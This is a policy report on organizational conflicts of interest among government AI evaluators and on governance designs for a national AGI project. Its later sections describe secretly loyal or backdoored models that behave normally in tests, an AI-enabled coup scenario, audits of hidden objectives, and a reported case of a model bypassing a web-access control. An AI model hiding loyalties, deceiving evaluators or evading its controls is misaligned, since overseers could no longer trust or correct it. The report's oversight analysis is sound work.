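Nakasone's move to OpenAI is at most evidence of contact between the company and the government. Cyber Command, which he used to lead, later bought $3.5 million of training from OpenAI. Many parts of the government were buying from the company by then, so the purchase would be suspicious only if Cyber Command had passed over a better offer or if he had spoken to his former colleagues about it. Neither has come to light.

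## Who tests frontier models for the government: conflict-of-interest rules

A company can have a conflict of interest even if all its employees follow the ethics rules for individuals. Boeing had one when it managed the Future Combat Systems program and also sold it software. Testing AI raises the same problem, because the companies that know how to test frontier models often sell to the labs that make them.

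### Three kinds of conflict

Procurement lawyers divide organizational conflicts of interest (OCIs) into impaired objectivity, biased ground rules and unequal access to information. These categories grew out of legal decisions, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild. The current regulation does not use the terms, but a 2025 proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition*, defines all three.

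Suppose a company sells labeled data, examples that people write and grade to train AI models. One lab pays it $300 million a year. A federal agency then pays it $10 million to write and run the tests that the agency will use to choose a model.

A contractor has impaired objectivity when it has a reason to give the government biased advice. If the company makes a 20 percent profit on $300 million of work for the lab and a 10 percent profit on a $10 million testing contract with the agency, it earns $60 million from the lab and $1 million from the tests. If a bad grade carried a 2 percent chance of losing the lab's business, the expected loss would be $1.2 million, more than the company's profit on the testing contract.

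Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a later contract that it could win. A company that tests models and also sells training data might mostly test the skills its data teaches, perhaps because it sincerely thinks they matter most. If the agency later buys training data, the requirements will suit what the company sells.

A contractor has unequal access to information when the government has given it information that its rivals lack and that would help it win a contract. While running the tests, the company might see the prices that several labs offered. If it later joined one of those labs in a bid, that lab would know which prices it had to beat. The company could also sell labs data that resembles the secret test questions. That would ruin the tests, but it might not count as unequal access, which covers only information that helps a bidder.

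In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office hired Scale AI to develop ways to test large language models, and in February 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing center approved it as its first outside evaluator. Scale was selling labeled data to leading labs at the time. That June, Meta bought 49 percent of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. There is no public evidence that Scale graded a customer leniently, but Meta's rivals would have good reason to distrust Scale's tests.

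### What officials can do about a conflict

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026) tells contracting officers to "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" significant conflicts before they award a contract. It does not define the three verbs, but in the example they could mean:

- To avoid the conflict, the agency could hire a tester that does not sell to labs, or use questions with a single right answer so that grading requires no judgment.
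- To neutralize it, the agency could let the company write the tests but bar it from related contracts for a fixed period.
- To mitigate it, the company could set up a firewall, with separate staff, computers and bonuses for the testing team.

The agency head or a senior delegate can also waive the rules by deciding in writing that applying them would not serve the government's interest.

A firewall works much better against leaks than against impaired objectivity. It can keep test questions from the sales team, but the company's owners still choose who runs the testing team, and they would still lose $60 million a year if the lab left.

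The regulation has a useful precedent for AI testers. A contractor that helps an agency process license applications may not advise the applicants during that work or for a reasonable time afterward. But the rule on evaluating bids mentions only a contractor that judges its own offer or a competitor's, not a customer's. In the example, an official would therefore have to rely on the general principle against roles that could bias a contractor's judgment. The proposed rule would close this gap by adding an example in which one of the bidders is the evaluator's client.

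As an exception, a company that develops new equipment and then writes its specifications may still sell it to the government, because the regulation treats the company's head start as "unavoidable". Companies can also help refine requirements as industry representatives under official supervision and then compete for the work. This second provision would probably cover the AI companies in the Genesis Mission's working group on model validation.

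The exception makes sense when dozens of firms could do the work, because the government gets good advice and can still choose among them. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so the exception could cover almost every company whose influence would be a concern.

### The update that Congress ordered

The conflict rules have barely changed since the 1960s, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*. Most of the detailed guidance comes from decisions on protests by losing bidders. The council that writes the regulation proposed an update in 2011 and withdrew it ten years later.

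In December 2022, the *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act* gave the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council 18 months to define the three kinds of conflict and provide standard contract clauses. The act also required an example in which a consulting firm lets the same employees advise a regulator and a company it regulates. Earlier that year, House investigators had reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the Food and Drug Administration and opioid makers.

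The deadline passed in June 2024, and the Pentagon, NASA and the General Services Administration published the proposed rule the following January. Bidders would have to disclose their conflicts, and any agreed plan to mitigate them would become part of the contract. But a contracting officer could accept the risk of impaired objectivity if the benefit of hiring the company outweighed it. The current rules cover every kind of purchase, whereas the proposed rule would exempt contracts for commercial products, so it could be weaker when an agency buys a lab's standard model.

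The Trump administration then began to rewrite the entire regulation. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* notes that the rewrite left out the January proposal, which the council said it would handle separately. The new model text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the old conflict rules almost word for word. Nearly all agencies have adopted the model texts, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. On September 18, 2026, the council formally proposed a new version of the part that contains the conflict rules.

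Officials still have to judge AI testers' conflicts of interest under existing rules. The first example in those rules is a company that helps design a submarine's powerplant and wants to sell the Navy the turbines.

### Testing without a procurement contract

The conflict-of-interest rules apply to procurement contracts, including contracts with nonprofits. They don't apply to other transactions, although an agency can negotiate similar terms. They also don't apply when a lab lets the government test its model for free, or when a lab hires its own evaluator.

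Losing bidders usually enforce conflict-of-interest rules, because they have a strong reason to look for the winner's conflicts and the right to protest. That enforcement is also missing when no one bids to test a model.

For testing outside procurement, it is more useful to ask who picks the evaluator, who pays it and who can dismiss it.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the testing |
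|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement with the Commerce Department's testing center | The government | Taxpayers | The government or the lab |
| Review before release under the June 2026 order | The president named the National Security Agency (NSA) | Taxpayers | The government, or the lab by declining to take part |
| Outside auditor under the White House accord | The lab | Presumably the lab | Presumably the lab |
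| Review by the nonprofit METR | The lab and METR agree | Mostly METR's donors | The lab or METR |

### The Commerce Department's testing center

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the government's main civilian tester of frontier models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

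In August 2024 the center signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. No lab can fire the center's staff or cut their pay, so they are more independent than private evaluators with the same skills. But a lab that dislikes the results can stop sharing its models.

The center has published some of its results. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart reported on their tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American models in performance and security. It did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them because anyone can download their weights. Because the center needs consent to test American models but not Chinese ones, it may find it easier to criticize the Chinese ones.

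In 2024 Congress allowed the center up to $10 million, while the British government had launched its own effort the year before with £100 million. The center's small budget helps explain why it turned to outside testers such as Scale.

NIST has also begun to write more tests of its own. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a July 2026 program that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If the data stays secret, labs cannot train their models on the answers, and no contractor can write a test that favors its own customers.

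Political pressure is harder to guard against. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The White House is not a contractor, but it has promoted American AI companies and might prefer not to hear that one of their models is dangerous. If so, political pressure on the center would benefit the labs even if they applied none themselves.

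### Review before release

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the voluntary review in President Trump's June 2026 order works:

1. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack.
2. The director of the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models pass it.
3. Labs that take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive them.

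The White House finished the testing framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official gave no immediate details on the metrics or on how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The start date was also undisclosed (Sherri Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The White House still had not released the document when CBS News later published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

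Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public hacking benchmark would help attackers and let labs train for the test. The government could still publicly list the models it has tested and say whether labs released any of them despite its objections.

The NSA doesn't need the labs' money, and few organizations know more about hacking. But it is part of the Pentagon, which buys the labs' models and was in a dispute with one of them for much of 2026. An agency has a reason to pass a model it wants quickly and to be strict with a lab it is angry at.

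The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the labs for income. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be a better check on the labs than on the NSA.

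The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to the best models is valuable, and without published criteria outsiders cannot tell whether officials awarded it on merit.

### The White House accord

Under the accord that six companies signed in September 2026, the labs arrange their own oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

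Outside auditors matter because internal controls can fail. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that an OpenAI model had recently bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The companies that signed the accord already had several of the recommended practices in place.

Each lab appoints its own auditor. If a board committee hires and fires the auditor, the auditor has some protection from a chief executive who dislikes its findings. That protection is weak at Meta, where Zuckerberg could replace the directors.

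Auditors also need standards, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop them. AIUC, a startup, has already released a standard with input from several AI companies. This resembles the problem of biased ground rules, except that no procurement official is involved who could object.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it allows for later laws or regulations. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

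### Should evaluators need a license?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would put some outside testing into law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

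Without licenses, the government could not disqualify an evaluator that was lenient with its clients. If labs also chose and paid their evaluators, a lenient one would probably gain business. The best argument against licensing is that officials could use it to exclude critics. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of METR makes that fear more plausible.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize and oversee several competing private bodies. A lab could choose one to certify it, and certified labs would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that competition would reveal which methods work.

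Ball recognizes that the private bodies could compete by lowering their standards, and includes safeguards against this. The safeguards would have to be strong, because the legal protection could be worth billions of dollars to a lab and only the certifier could deny it.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work for Anthropic is a good test of what an outside reviewer can do without legal powers. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims the company did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

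METR also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. That is unusually blunt for a reviewer that needs the company's cooperation. METR has said it does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations, though labs have given it free model access and computing credits.

METR also saw examples that the public version left out, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they could show attackers where the monitoring fails. METR's approach is a sensible compromise because it told readers that the withheld evidence was less reassuring.

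Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a review that criticized it. But it could decline the next review, and a lab with more to hide might never allow one. A reviewer that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its findings, even if it takes no money.

### What happened when other industries changed the rules

Public companies have long chosen and paid the accountants who audit them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made each company's independent directors responsible for hiring and paying its auditor. It also created a regulator that inspects auditors and can bar them from auditing public companies.

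In 2023 the audit regulator found that 46 percent of the audits it inspected lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down to 39 percent the next year. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so these rates probably overstate the problem. The White House accord includes a similar board committee but has no equivalent of the regulator or the consulting ban.

Aircraft certification gives the manufacturer an even larger role. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the government's behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress in 2020 required the FAA to approve each of these employees and banned the company from interfering with them. In 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still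 retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Government approval of evaluators helps less if the company still sets their pay.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

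The experiment combined several changes, so it is unclear which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's ability to deceive its developers. Still, the experiment is the best evidence that an evaluator's reports depend on who picks and pays it. In an AI version, labs would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign the evaluators, and a second team would repeat some of the tests.

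### Are there enough independent testers?

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude almost everyone who can do the work. Many people who understand frontier models have worked at a lab, sell services to one or hope to join one. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, more than 600 small accounting firms stopped auditing public companies. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that the firms that left had generally done lower-quality audits than those that stayed. But there are far fewer AI evaluators to lose, and some of those with the most serious conflicts of interest may be among the best.

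The government may need fewer testers than it seems. If six labs each released five major models a year, and a team of 20 spent a month on each model, the work would take 600 person-months, or 50 people working full time. At $1 million a person, including computing, that would cost $50 million a year, less than 1 percent of what the Pentagon earmarked for the nine AI firms in the last fiscal year. Releases tend to cluster, so the actual number of testers would be higher. But the shortage seems to be mostly a problem of pay and hiring, which the government could fix.

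The rules should be strictest about current financial ties. An evaluator should not sell to a lab or own shares in it while testing its models, because a firewall cannot remove the incentive to favor the lab. Past employment at a lab is a smaller problem, and banning it would exclude too many good people. Several organizations could write the tests together so that no single one sets the rules.

Sometimes the only qualified evaluator will have a conflict, and a waiver will be better than no test. The government should then publish the waiver with the test results, so that readers can decide how much to trust them. Current rules require officials to put a waiver in the contract file but don't require them to publish it.

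## Designs for a single national AI project and the limits they put on contractors

Testing a model honestly helps only if officials can act on a bad result, which usually means moving the work to another lab. A national project that relied on one company could remove that option. In the older cases, the government lost money, time or freedom of action because it depended on a contractor. Some researchers worry that with AGI, this dependence could eventually lead a country to lose control of its own government.

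### From one contract to concentrated power

No country has run a single national AI project, so this account of how a contractor could capture one is a series of plausible steps. Suppose the US government decides that one lab should build AGI for the country.

1. Officials give that lab the contract, along with public money and government data. Its engineers learn what the government wants before any rival does.
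2. The lab gets chips first. If four labs would each have bought 2 million of the 8 million best chips made in a year, and a priority order sends 5 million to the chosen lab, the other three get 1 million each. The chosen lab goes from an equal share to five times as many chips as any rival.
3. The government restricts the rivals, either by banning large training runs outside the project or by leaving too few chips for them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow a ban in practice without anyone nationalizing a lab, though this reading of the law is contested.
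4. The project becomes secret. There are good reasons for this, since China would try to steal the model, but outsiders can no longer compare the lab's work with anyone else's. Officials mostly hear about its progress from the lab.
5. As the models become more dangerous, the project limits who can use them without restrictions. The people who keep full access are probably a few executives and senior officials.

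The first four steps have precedents. Boeing got the Army's program to itself, and SpaceX ended up without a ready rival for crew flights. Belfield (2024) recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the government put much of the Manhattan Project's wartime money into a secret account that the vice president, the cabinet and Congress did not know about.

Together these steps make the contractor very hard to replace. The Pentagon could replace Claude because rival labs had comparable models, but after the third step they might not. The fifth step changes what a contractor can do with its position. Lockheed can charge too much for F-35 parts, but it can't use the jets without the military's pilots. Someone with a powerful model's weights and enough chips can use the model without asking anyone.

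### Hidden loyalties and other dangers specific to AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and soldiers and civil servants can refuse. AI that could replace those people would remove that protection. The authors describe three dangers:

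- AI systems might openly obey one leader, such as a president who insists that military robots put presidential orders first.
- AI systems might have a secret loyalty. They would appear to serve the government while working for whoever built them.
- A few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy.

Secret loyalty is the danger a contractor is best placed to create. A chief executive whose company had automated its research could tell its AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to the generation they built. Eventually the military would buy one of their descendants, which would behave normally in every test. This is more ambitious than a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular trigger. A secretly loyal model would have to pursue the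 executive's interests in situations nobody had planned for.

The evidence for this is thin. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until a trigger appears, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover. They also thought it would be very hard to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model without coworkers noticing. Their worry depends on AI taking over the developers' work, which would remove most of the technical difficulty and most of the people who might notice.

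Automated research could also make a small lead enormous. In Davidson's judgment, there is a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that estimate is even roughly right, the usual remedy of rebidding the contract when it expires would come far too late.

A single project makes contractor capture harder to catch. No outside lab would understand the newest techniques well enough to audit it, and the government could not use one lab's AI to watch another's. Every agency would also depend on the same supplier, so one hidden flaw would reach all of them.

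### Three designs

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make AGI development safer if the US government takes direct control of it, without taking a position on whether it should. Much of the labs' staff would probably move into the project as federal employees or contractors. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block large training runs and new internal uses of a model. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the boards that oversee nuclear safety. The president could halt training at once. Any member of the technical staff could also do so, but would need approval from increasingly senior people for a longer pause.

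Her seven safety features cover reporting, emergency pauses, the board, audits, diplomacy, treaty verification and automated research. None deals with contracts, and she leaves the concentration of power to other work. A board confined to technical safety could stop a dangerous training run but might have no say over whether one company got all the work.

Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modeled on the F-35 program. A lead contractor would work with subcontractors from the member countries. The US government would make the decisions after consulting the other partners, who could withdraw. The partners would begin with a pilot and commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, until a newer generation arrived.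 Licensed companies and agencies in each country could hold copies of the model, much as power stations receive fuel from a central enrichment plant.

Belfield thinks companies would take part willingly only if they could profit. He is probably right, since much of their staff's pay is in shares. He concedes that the F-35 is notorious for overruns, but the government's lack of technical data on the jet is a more worrying precedent for a partnership that would rely on a lead contractor. The right to withdraw would also lose much of its value once the partnership had first claim on the best chips, because a company that left could no longer compete at the frontier.

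The third design borrows from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies formed in 1964 to own a global satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the AI research organization Forethought, describes how COMSAT, a private company Congress had authorized in 1962, managed the network and hired other firms through competition to build the satellites. COMSAT was created partly to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, but telecommunications carriers still received half of its shares and six of its 15 board seats.

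COMSAT later lost the job of managing Intelsat. The founding agreement was temporary and required the members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreement transferred management to Intelsat itself by 1979 and capped the American share of the votes, originally 60.1 percent, at 40 percent. A contractor is much easier to replace when the original agreement sets a time for reconsidering the terms.

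Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history, though its author expects many of the details to be wrong. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would own the models and hire one or more labs to develop them. Members would stop training the largest models outside the project. Companies could invest and share the profits, but only countries could vote.

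The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which lab to hire and when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. The founders' consent would be the main constraint on the United States, which might hold more than two thirds of the votes by itself. If companies bought all 23 percent of the shares open to outside investors, and only countries' shares counted, it would hold 52 of 77 votes.

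These rules could also entrench the chosen lab. If replacing it counts as a major decision, four founders or the United States alone could block the change, so a lab with White House support would be almost impossible to remove. The treaty could avoid this by giving every development contract an end date. Keeping the lab would then require the two-thirds vote.

| | US government project | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
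|---|---|---|---|
| Who would own the weights | Presumably the government | Presumably the partnership, with licensed copies | The international organization |
| Who would employ the researchers | The government and its contractors | The lead contractor and subcontractors | The lab or labs it hires |
| How companies would be paid | Not covered by the safety features | Contracts and a share of the profits | Development contracts, plus returns for investors |
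| Who could stop the project | The president, the board and, briefly, any technical employee | The US government; others could only withdraw | Founding governments, through kill switches in the data centers |

### Safeguards in the contract

Hiring two or more competing labs lets the government compare their work and move money away from a poor performer. But dividing the chips gives each lab a smaller training run, so a government in a hurry will be tempted to combine the labs. A second supplier can also fail, as Boeing did with Starliner, and leave the buyer paying extra to keep it going. Davidson and colleagues warn that several arms makers could all use one lab's AI to design their weapons, so any hidden loyalty in that AI would spread to every weapon. To prevent this, each lab would have to train its own models without relying on another's. Competition still seems the most valuable safeguard,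 because most of the others depend on someone outside the winning company understanding the technology.

Government ownership of the weights would stop a company from switching off the model. The government would have to buy the weights from the labs. To avoid the F-35 program's mistake with technical data, it should settle the price and secure the training code and data before it chooses a winner. Ownership would not remove a secret loyalty from the model. Engineers can detect later changes to the weights by computing a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from the finished weights and storing it in several places, since any change to the weights produces a different code. But the fingerprint would not detect a loyalty that someone put in during training.

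Capping a lab's fee would limit only a small part of what it could gain. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and pays the lab a fee of 2 percent, or $2 billion, roughly the rate across the Energy Department's laboratory contracts. If the lab is worth $900 billion and what its staff learn raises that value by 5 percent, its owners gain another $45 billion. Halving the fee would cut their total gain only from $47 billion to $46 billion. The government could instead claim a share of the revenue from later products, but the two sides would keep arguing about which products owed something to the project. A revenue share would also give officials a financial reason to go easy on the lab.

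The rules for federally funded research and development centers address this problem more directly. These centers, which include the nuclear weapons laboratories and the centers that MITRE runs, do long-term research that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can do as well. The Federal Acquisition Regulation gives them unusual access to government and company secrets. In return, they must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and tell the sponsoring agency about their affairs. They may not use their privileged information or facilities to compete with private firms, and they may not bid against companies for other federal work. Each agreement lasts at most five years, and the agency must review it before renewal.

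Under these rules, the operator of an AI center could not turn what it learned into a commercial chatbot. But the ban on bidding does not have to cover the operator's parent company. If Google ran the center through a subsidiary, its other divisions could still bid for federal contracts, and the parent's interests would still shape who ran the center. A ban that also covered the parent would require a frontier lab to give up most of its business, so no lab would agree to it. The operator would more likely be a new nonprofit staffed with people from the labs. Because it could not offer them shares, it would recruit slowly, and the best researchers might refuse to join. Those who later left would still take their knowledge with them.

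### Safeguards outside the contractor

In-house technical staff could check a lab's claims and prepare to take over if it left. Five hundred people at $1 million each a year, including computing, would cost $500 million a year, or half a percent of a $100 billion project. The Army's experts on Future Combat Systems could not stay independent. To do so, the in-house staff would have to keep out of the lab's daily decisions. They would also need AI as good as the contractor's, because if thousands of AI agents write the training code, a few hundred people reading it unaided will miss almost everything.

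Independent auditors face the same problem and also need deep access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and others in which teams searched a model for an objective that its makers had hidden. The teams that could examine the training data found it, and a team that could only ask the model questions did not. Labs will resist giving auditors the data and code because it makes the auditors another target for spies, but an auditor who can only query the model is very unlikely to find a hidden loyalty.

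Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one that oversaw reconstruction in Afghanistan. Inspectors general can subpoena records, which an evaluator invited in by a lab cannot do. They work for the government, so a contractor could not dismiss one, though a president might. Another difficulty is that few people understand both auditing and AI. She would also let employees, including contractors' employees, challenge a safety decision through a representative who keeps their names secret. A panel of experts outside their chain of command would have to rule on the challenge. This matters in a secret project because the lab's own staff may be the only people who know that something is wrong.

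Reporting to Congress takes few resources, though each additional reader adds some risk of leaks. It gives the facts to people who control the budget and do not work for the president. Davidson and colleagues want members of all major parties to receive the reports. But the reports may be wrong, as the Pentagon's count of its production contracts was, or incomplete, since the White House's November 2026 order limits what contractors may tell Congress. A report also changes little if the money has already been spent. Congress could fund one training run at a time and release the next payment only after its auditors had checked the last report. The broad multiyear authority that the China commission requested for a project would remove most of that leverage.

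### Companies over the state, the state over companies, or both together

People who fear that companies will capture the state can cite nearly every case from Future Combat Systems to Starshield. To prevent capture, they would have the government hold the model weights and hire strong technical staff, keep the operator out of the commercial market, and never award the work to a single firm. Some of them are reassured by the state's power to seize a company that becomes too strong. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* makes this point but adds that the threat of seizure does not constrain a project the government runs itself. Seizing a company would also require officials to notice the danger while they still controlled the police and the army.

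People who fear government abuse of power, rather than contractor capture, can cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They worry that if the government owned the weights, a president could use a frontier model with no supplier able to object. They would keep several labs private and independent, limit public money to things the market neglects, such as security, and bar officials from punishing a company's other business when it refuses a contract term. Davidson and colleagues lean this way, since they prefer partnerships to nationalization and want contracts that let each side veto dangerous projects. A company's veto, like Anthropic's limits, can be criticized as a form of private control.

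A mutual veto offers no protection when both sides want the same thing. Some fear a fusion of government and company in which the president gets obedient AI, the company gets a protected monopoly, and neither has a reason to expose the other. In a hypothetical scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the head of a government project replaces its human researchers with AI that answers only to him, makes later models secretly loyal, and finally uses military robots to surround the White House. Whether he is an official or a contractor makes little difference to the scenario.

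A designer worried about fusion would give real power to Congress, the courts, rival labs and allied governments, all of which would lose from such a deal. Forethought's draft goes furthest, with kill switches and divided weights. The project would encrypt the weights and give each of its nine founders a part, and nobody could reassemble the model without six of the parts. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because a computer needs the weights in usable form to run the model. Half the data centers would be on American soil, where a president could send troops. Several allies rely on the United States for their defense and might hesitate to use the kill switches.

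Fears of capture by companies, by the state, or by both lead to opposite advice about who should own the weights, but all three are reasons to want at least one capable lab outside the project with enough chips to stay close to it. People who are more afraid of a race argue against this. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that several developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralizing would be bad because it concentrates power, but calls the overall question very unclear. The later Forethought draft tentatively favors an international project with a monopoly, partly to gain time for safety work.

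Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject all of these designs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction by default. They rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control over AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and low-risk only for misuse by others. They want governments to first build the means to halt AI development worldwide.

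A company paid for reaching milestones loses money whenever a national AI project's board pauses the work, so it has a reason to play down the warning signs that would cause a pause. The government could remove that reason by continuing to cover the company's staff costs and pay it a modest fee while training is stopped. Paying idle researchers would cost little compared with a training run that should not have gone ahead.
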